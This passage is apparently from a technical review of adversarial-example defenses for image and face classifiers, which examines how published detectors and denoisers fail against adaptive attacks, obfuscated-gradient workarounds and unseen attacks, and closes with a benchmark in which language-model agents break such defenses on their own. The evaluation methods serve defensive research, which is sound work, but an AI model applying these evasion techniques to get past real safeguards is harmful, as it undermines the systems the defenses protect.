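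Without a defense, MI-FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy to 1.3%, so the denoiser accounts for most of the recovery. Retraining added another 8 to 15 points. A smaller denoiser, with one attention unit per block instead of four, reached only 62.6% accuracy on PGD.

These results support using wavelets as one input to a learned denoiser, a weaker claim than Agarwal and colleagues made for classical methods alone. All four attacks follow the sign of the gradient, so the results do not show that the defense works against DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. Pramanick and colleagues do not report an attack computed through the denoiser and classifier together. They report clean accuracy only for the undefended classifier, so their results do not show how many clean images the full system misclassifies.

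### Masking pixels during training

PixelMask is used only during training, when the developer adds copies of images with some pixels masked. The trained network receives ordinary, complete images. Every attack is unseen, because training includes no adversarially perturbed images.

*Cognitive data augmentation for adversarial defense via pixel masking* names dropout and DropConnect as inspirations. Dropout switches off random units in a network, while DropConnect switches off random connections between units. Both discourage the network from depending on any one unit or connection, and masking discourages it from depending on any one pixel. The abstract does not specify how PixelMask chooses the pixels, how many it masks or what values replace them.

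A classifier that depends less on single pixels can still be vulnerable to PGD. Suppose two linear classifiers each take the same 100 pixels, all with brightness 1. Classifier A gives one pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, while classifier B gives every pixel a weight of 0.01. Both produce a total of 1. If half the pixels are removed at random, A's total falls to 0 half of the time, but B's usually stays near 0.5. Training on masked images would therefore favor B.

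If an attacker may lower every pixel by 0.1, the total of A falls by 0.1, and the total of B falls by 100 × 0.01 × 0.1, which is also 0.1. B is therefore no more robust than A against this attack. It is more robust against attacks that limit the sum of the squared changes, because an attacker who alters many pixels under that limit can change each one only slightly. Deep networks are not linear, so masking may help them in other ways, but how much it helps has to be measured by experiment.

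The group tested PixelMask on multiple databases and network designs against gray-box, white-box and unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, it improved recognition under PGD attacks by at least 22.69%. The group also reports that PixelMask maintains or improves accuracy on clean images, which would be an advantage over defenses that reduce that accuracy.

The PGD figure is hard to interpret because the abstract omits the accuracy without PixelMask, the size of the perturbation and the number of steps. The 22.69% could also mean either percentage points or a relative improvement. If PGD had reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to 1%, roughly what MI-FGSM did to the classifier in *Trans-defense*, a gain of 22.69 points would raise it to only about 24%. If a weaker attack had left accuracy at 50%, the same gain in points would raise it to about 73%, while a relative improvement of 22.69% would raise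 it to about 61%.

### Can augmentation do this alone?

PixelMask is one of several methods that add altered images to the training data. The most similar is Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image. CutMix fills the patch with part of another image, and MixUp blends two whole images and their labels.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, tested these methods together with adversarial training. Adversarial training often suffers from robust overfitting: after a certain point, accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising while accuracy on perturbed test images falls. Three earlier studies had found that extra augmentation did not improve the best result. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it did if they also averaged the network's weights over the course of training:

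θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ is the set of current weights, θ′ is the running average that the finished network uses, and τ is 0.999, so the average changes slowly. The researchers say averaging helps because it combines the strengths of successive versions of the network, which have similar overall accuracy but make mistakes on different images.

When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the best network classified 60.07% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The previous best without extra data was 57.20%. The attacks included runs of 100 and 200 steps with several restarts, a far more demanding test than a few steps of PGD. On a smaller network, CutMix improved on ordinary cropping by 3.06 points and MixUp by 0.91. Cutout still showed robust overfitting and was among the methods that gained least from averaging.

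All of these networks were also trained on perturbed images. The experiments show that augmentation can improve adversarial training by a few points, but they don't show that masked images can replace it.

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, examined what augmentation contributes by itself. They noticed that earlier studies had usually altered a fixed share of the images and had always combined a new augmentation with classical ones, such as flips and rotations. Any gain could therefore have come from the classical augmentations. Their review of earlier work on Cutout found mixed results. One study found no effect on robustness, another found that Cutout made networks worse at handling corrupted images, and Rebuffi and colleagues found an improvement when it was added to adversarial training.

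To separate these influences, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested five newer augmentations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without the classical ones, at ten augmentation probabilities. They measured how often PGD attacks caused errors. They also estimated how often a network's predicted class changes at random points a fixed distance from an image, because a network with a very irregular boundary between classes should be easier to attack.

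The newer augmentations improved robustness only when combined with classical ones. Used alone, they could make a network more vulnerable than it was without augmentation. The share of altered images also had a strong effect, although earlier papers had treated it as unimportant.

This evidence about PixelMask is indirect, and masking scattered pixels may work differently from cutting out a patch. Still, it makes a gain of 22.69% from masking alone surprising enough to need careful controls. A convincing test would train otherwise identical networks with and without PixelMask, repeat the comparison without flips and crops, and vary the share of masked images. It would also run the same attack on an adversarially trained network, because PixelMask could greatly improve on an unprotected network and still be well behind that standard defense.

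## Do the defenses work against an attacker who knows about them?

In three papers from 2017, 2018 and 2020, Nicholas Carlini and various co-authors re-tested 32 published defenses and at least partly defeated 30 of them. None of the 32 came from Singh's group, but this doesn't show that the group's defenses are strong, because the papers tested only a selection of defenses. The 2020 paper covered only work from three machine learning conferences, and the group published its three defenses in journals. Whether the re-tests cast doubt on the group's defenses depends on how closely those defenses resemble the broken ones.

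### Detectors that use hidden layers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the developer trained it but has no access to the finished version. Six detectors did much worse than their developers had reported even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. Five gave no extra protection against that attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

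Several of the ten detectors used hidden layers, as the 2019 detector from Singh's group does. Metzen and colleagues' detector recognized 99% of images from FGSM and another simple attack. On images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, its best version caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together, the detector failed completely. The perturbations had to be 34% larger on average, but the images still looked the same as the originals. In a test on handwritten digits, perturbations designed against a copy of the detector that was trained on different images evaded the real detector 84% of the time, and somewhat larger perturbations evaded it 98% of the time.

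The detector most similar to the 2019 one is by Li and colleagues and also uses SVMs. It has a separate SVM for each layer and rejects an image if any SVM flags it. Li and colleagues reported that the first SVM caught 80% of perturbed images with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on images from their own attack and tested it on the same attack, without trying to evade it. On CIFAR-10, the first SVM caught 56% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged 40% of clean ones, and the full set of SVMs flagged 98% of clean images.

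Another detector measured how typical an image's activations are in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the perturbed images looked more typical than the originals. This is a problem for any detector that relies on perturbed images being atypical.

Goswami and colleagues' detector reduces each layer to one distance and feeds all the distances to a single SVM. The distance formula is smooth almost everywhere, so an attacker who has the network and the stored averages can calculate how each pixel affects the distances. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many detectors fail when an image's features at some inner layer match those of an ordinary image from another class. A face whose activations matched a clean photograph of someone else at one layer would also match it at every later layer. Earlier layers could still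 differ enough to reveal the attack, so this detector may be harder to evade than one that uses a single layer. The 2019 paper reports no experiment that would settle this.

Such an experiment also has to be done well. One of the ten detectors was Bayesian uncertainty, which Goswami and colleagues compared with their own. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the perturbed images. They found that the formula they were optimizing suited their algorithm badly, and they evaded the detector after replacing the formula. If they had stopped at the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

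### Defenses that hide the gradient

Attacks such as PGD follow the network's gradients. If a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before classification, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change still alters the rounded value, so perturbations that fool the classifier still exist and are only harder to find using gradients.

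Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them made gradients useless through operations without a usable slope, randomness or very long computations. They estimated the missing gradients in other ways and defeated six of these defenses completely and one partly. One of the defeated defenses cleaned each incoming image with a transformation, such as compressing it as a JPEG or deleting random pixels and filling them in again. The best transformation had kept accuracy on ImageNet above 60%, but the new attack reduced it to 0%. Adversarial training, which does not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

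Agarwal and colleagues attribute the strength of the transform-based defense partly to its "non-differential nature", which presumably means that an attacker cannot compute gradients through it. The 2018 results show that blocking gradients is weak protection. The description is also doubtful, because a wavelet transform consists of weighted sums, which have constant gradients. In the Haar transform, for example, raising the top-left pixel by 1 always raises the diagonal difference by 1/4. The sine transform is a weighted sum too, and the score of an SVM with a common kernel is a smooth function of its inputs. The denoising step may contain jumps if it sets small values to zero, but an attacker could use the kind of approximation there that defeated the 2018 defenses.

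Singh's group has itself computed gradients through a wavelet transform. *WaveTransform* (Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) splits an image into coarse content and fine detail, changes those values in the direction that raises the network's error, and rebuilds the image. With each pixel limited to a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255, the attack cut the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10 from 94.38% to 0.16%. PGD was slightly stronger, cutting it to 0.06%, but WaveTransform lets the attacker choose whether to change the coarse content, the fine detail or both. Changing only the coarse content still reduced accuracy to 3.11%, and a filter that removes fine detail would leave much of such a perturbation in place.

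Anshumaan and colleagues then tried WaveTransform on three defended networks. One defense, which smooths the network's early filters, had improved accuracy under PGD by 30%, but under WaveTransform accuracy fell slightly further, to 0.11%. The two adversarially trained networks stayed much more accurate. One fell from 87.03% on clean images to 60.81%, and the other from 84.92% to 62.73%. These figures probably overstate the two networks' robustness, since white-box attacks had already reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network to 46%.

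The paper does not test the group's own wavelet-based detector, although WaveTransform would have been an obvious attack to try on it. Even a good result would have shown only that the detector can handle one more unseen attack, because WaveTransform does not use the detector's score.

### When is PGD an adaptive attack?

Developers had already run adaptive evaluations on nearly all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested. All thirteen still lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most ended up no better than an undefended network. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. All the developers agreed that the attacks worked, except one team that did not reply.

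PGD can count as an adaptive attack on PixelMask if it uses the gradients of the PixelMask-trained network, but it must also run until it stops improving. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps to reach that point. With only a few steps, PGD may miss perturbations that a longer run would find.

The abstract of *Cognitive data augmentation for adversarial defense via pixel masking* does not give the number of PGD steps, the network used to compute the gradients, or the number of random restarts.

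A few more measurements would show whether PGD was working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- a single-step attack beats one with many steps
- an attacker without access to the network beats one with full access
- random search finds perturbations that the gradient attack misses
- larger perturbations do not succeed more often, or even unlimited ones fail on some images

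One of the 2018 defenses showed the second sign. It converted pixel values into a coarse code and added adversarial training, and its developers reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. Images perturbed against a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack was clearly missing perturbations that worked. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

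PixelMask is not designed to hide gradients, but training can accidentally produce a network with misleading gradients, so the checks are still worth running. They can reveal a bad evaluation, but passing them does not prove that an evaluation is good. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defenses that inject random noise into the network and concluded that a defense can pass these checks while still hiding its gradients.

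Another training-only defense from the group shows how much depends on the source of the gradients. In *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound*, Chhabra, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) retrained a network on images with random noise, setting the amount for each image by its distance to the nearest image of another class. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner perturbations reduced the original network's accuracy from 83.91% on clean images to 12.10%, while the retrained network reached 86.03% on the same perturbed images.

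That result looks much less impressive given that Chhabra and colleagues computed the perturbations on the original network. A perturbation that only just fools one network often has little effect on another. Larger perturbations carried over better, and with FGSM perturbations of 16 brightness levels, the retrained network classified only 22.80% of images correctly. Chhabra and colleagues also describe a white-box PGD test, but they give only margins over competing methods, such as "atleast 29.84%" on CIFAR-10, rather than accuracies. Goodfellow and colleagues had found years earlier that training on random noise did very little against FGSM.

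Chhabra and colleagues, who include Singh and Vatsa, write in their review of earlier work that most existing defenses except adversarial training are ineffective against optimization-based attacks, citing a 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. They also describe the group's hidden-layer and transform-based detectors and do not exempt them. They note that adversarial training has weaknesses too, including black-box attacks and risks to privacy.

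### An outside comparison on faces

The *FaceGuard* comparison, in which the hidden-layer detector averaged 79.4%, also covers the transform-based detector, the group's universal-perturbation detector UAP-D, and SmartBox, a toolbox the group released in 2018 for comparing defenses. Deb and colleagues designed the attacks to fool a face matcher without considering the detectors, so none of these tests is adaptive. The table gives percentage accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

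| Attack | Transform-based, trained on all six attacks | UAP-D, trained on all six attacks | UAP-D, trained on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool | SmartBox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 94.4 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| PGD | 95.4 | 74.3 | 69.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepFool | 91.2 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 51.3 |
| AdvFaces | 74.3 | 51.1 | 60.8 | 54.9 |
| GFLM | 51.7 | 65.3 | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| SemanticAdv | 87.0 | 76.8 | 50.3 | 62.1 |

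The transform-based detector did well on the three attacks that add faint noise to the picture and was near chance on GFLM, which warps the face. The paper reports an average of 87.03%, but the six results average 82.3%. The printed average matches the SemanticAdv result. It cannot be right if the other five results are, because even a perfect score on SemanticAdv would raise the average to only 84.5%. With the corrected average, the detector beat the hidden-layer method by about three points.

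UAP-D did poorly throughout, but it was designed to detect only universal perturbations, and none of the six attacks is one. It also failed to generalize to attacks missing from its training data. It performed at chance on GFLM and SemanticAdv when trained without them, and when trained on AdvFaces, GFLM and SemanticAdv, it scored 50.3–52.0% on the other three attacks.

The SmartBox figures are of little use for judging the group's own ideas, because the method Deb and colleagues ran, listed as "Adaptive Noise", appears to be the same kind of noise-reduction detector that Goswami and colleagues treated as a competitor. Its results are identical whichever attacks were in the training data, perhaps because it does not learn from examples of attacks.

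Deb and colleagues did not run their unseen-attack tests on the hidden-layer or transform-based detector, so the higher scores of these two come only from attacks they had trained on. Such scores can drop sharply on unfamiliar attacks. The plain convolutional network averaged 97.5% when it had trained on all six attacks, but scored about 50% on GFLM and SemanticAdv when it had trained only on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool.

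Adversarial training also did badly on faces. Under attack, the undefended matcher ArcFace accepted 34.3% of true matches at a 0.1% false accept rate. Each of four defenses that retrain the matcher, including standard adversarial training, lowered this to between 11.2% and 18.0%. They also lowered acceptance of clean true matches from 99.8% to between 87.6% and 96.9%. A competitor made these measurements, but they are a reason not to assume that adversarial training's success on small object photographs carries over to face verification.

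### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Testing on unseen attacks has become more systematic. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition at a major biometrics conference. The organizers gave the teams ten attacks for training and kept the test images secret. The test used four attacks, three of them new to the teams. Two of the new attacks, black grid lines and changes to the high-order bits of pixels, closely resemble distortions that Singh's group had used since 2018.

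The best detector, a small convolutional network, missed 0.19% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. It was trained to identify each of the ten training attacks, and it added up their scores. Grid lines were the hardest attack to detect for every team. One detector ranked a random perturbed image above a random clean one 98.9% of the time overall, but only 77.3% for grid lines.

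A separate contest asked teams to build recognizers that still work on perturbed faces. The winner blurred each image before recognition, which worked better than a deep network designed to restore the image. Among attacks meant to prevent a true match, blurring limited two variants of FGSM to success rates of 14% and 41%, but grid lines still succeeded 71% of the time and bit changes 82%. An adversarially trained entry came last, but it was a poor recognizer even on clean faces, with an error rate of 39%.

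Tremoço and colleagues computed the gradient-based attacks on a public face network that was not among the entries. The results therefore show how well the defenses handle unfamiliar attacks from someone who cannot see the defenses, a realistic situation for many commercial systems. No one tried to design a perturbation against the winning detector.

Akshay Agarwal, first author of the transform-based defense, now studies printed patches that fool a classifier when stuck on an object. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) detect these patches by feeding a standard network's features to classical classifiers such as SVMs, an approach close to the 2019 detector's. They test on patches from the training set, patches missing from it, and images with added camera-like noise. The patches come from an existing collection and were optimized against three image classifiers, so the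 tests do not include an attacker who adapts a patch to the detector.

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert for each defense, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no one could automate them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models could carry out these attacks alone. Their agent broke 75% of defenses written as student exercises but 13% of defenses from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the research defenses. Language models have improved greatly since early 2025, so that share is probably higher now, and it has become cheaper for developers to have a new defense attacked before they publish it.
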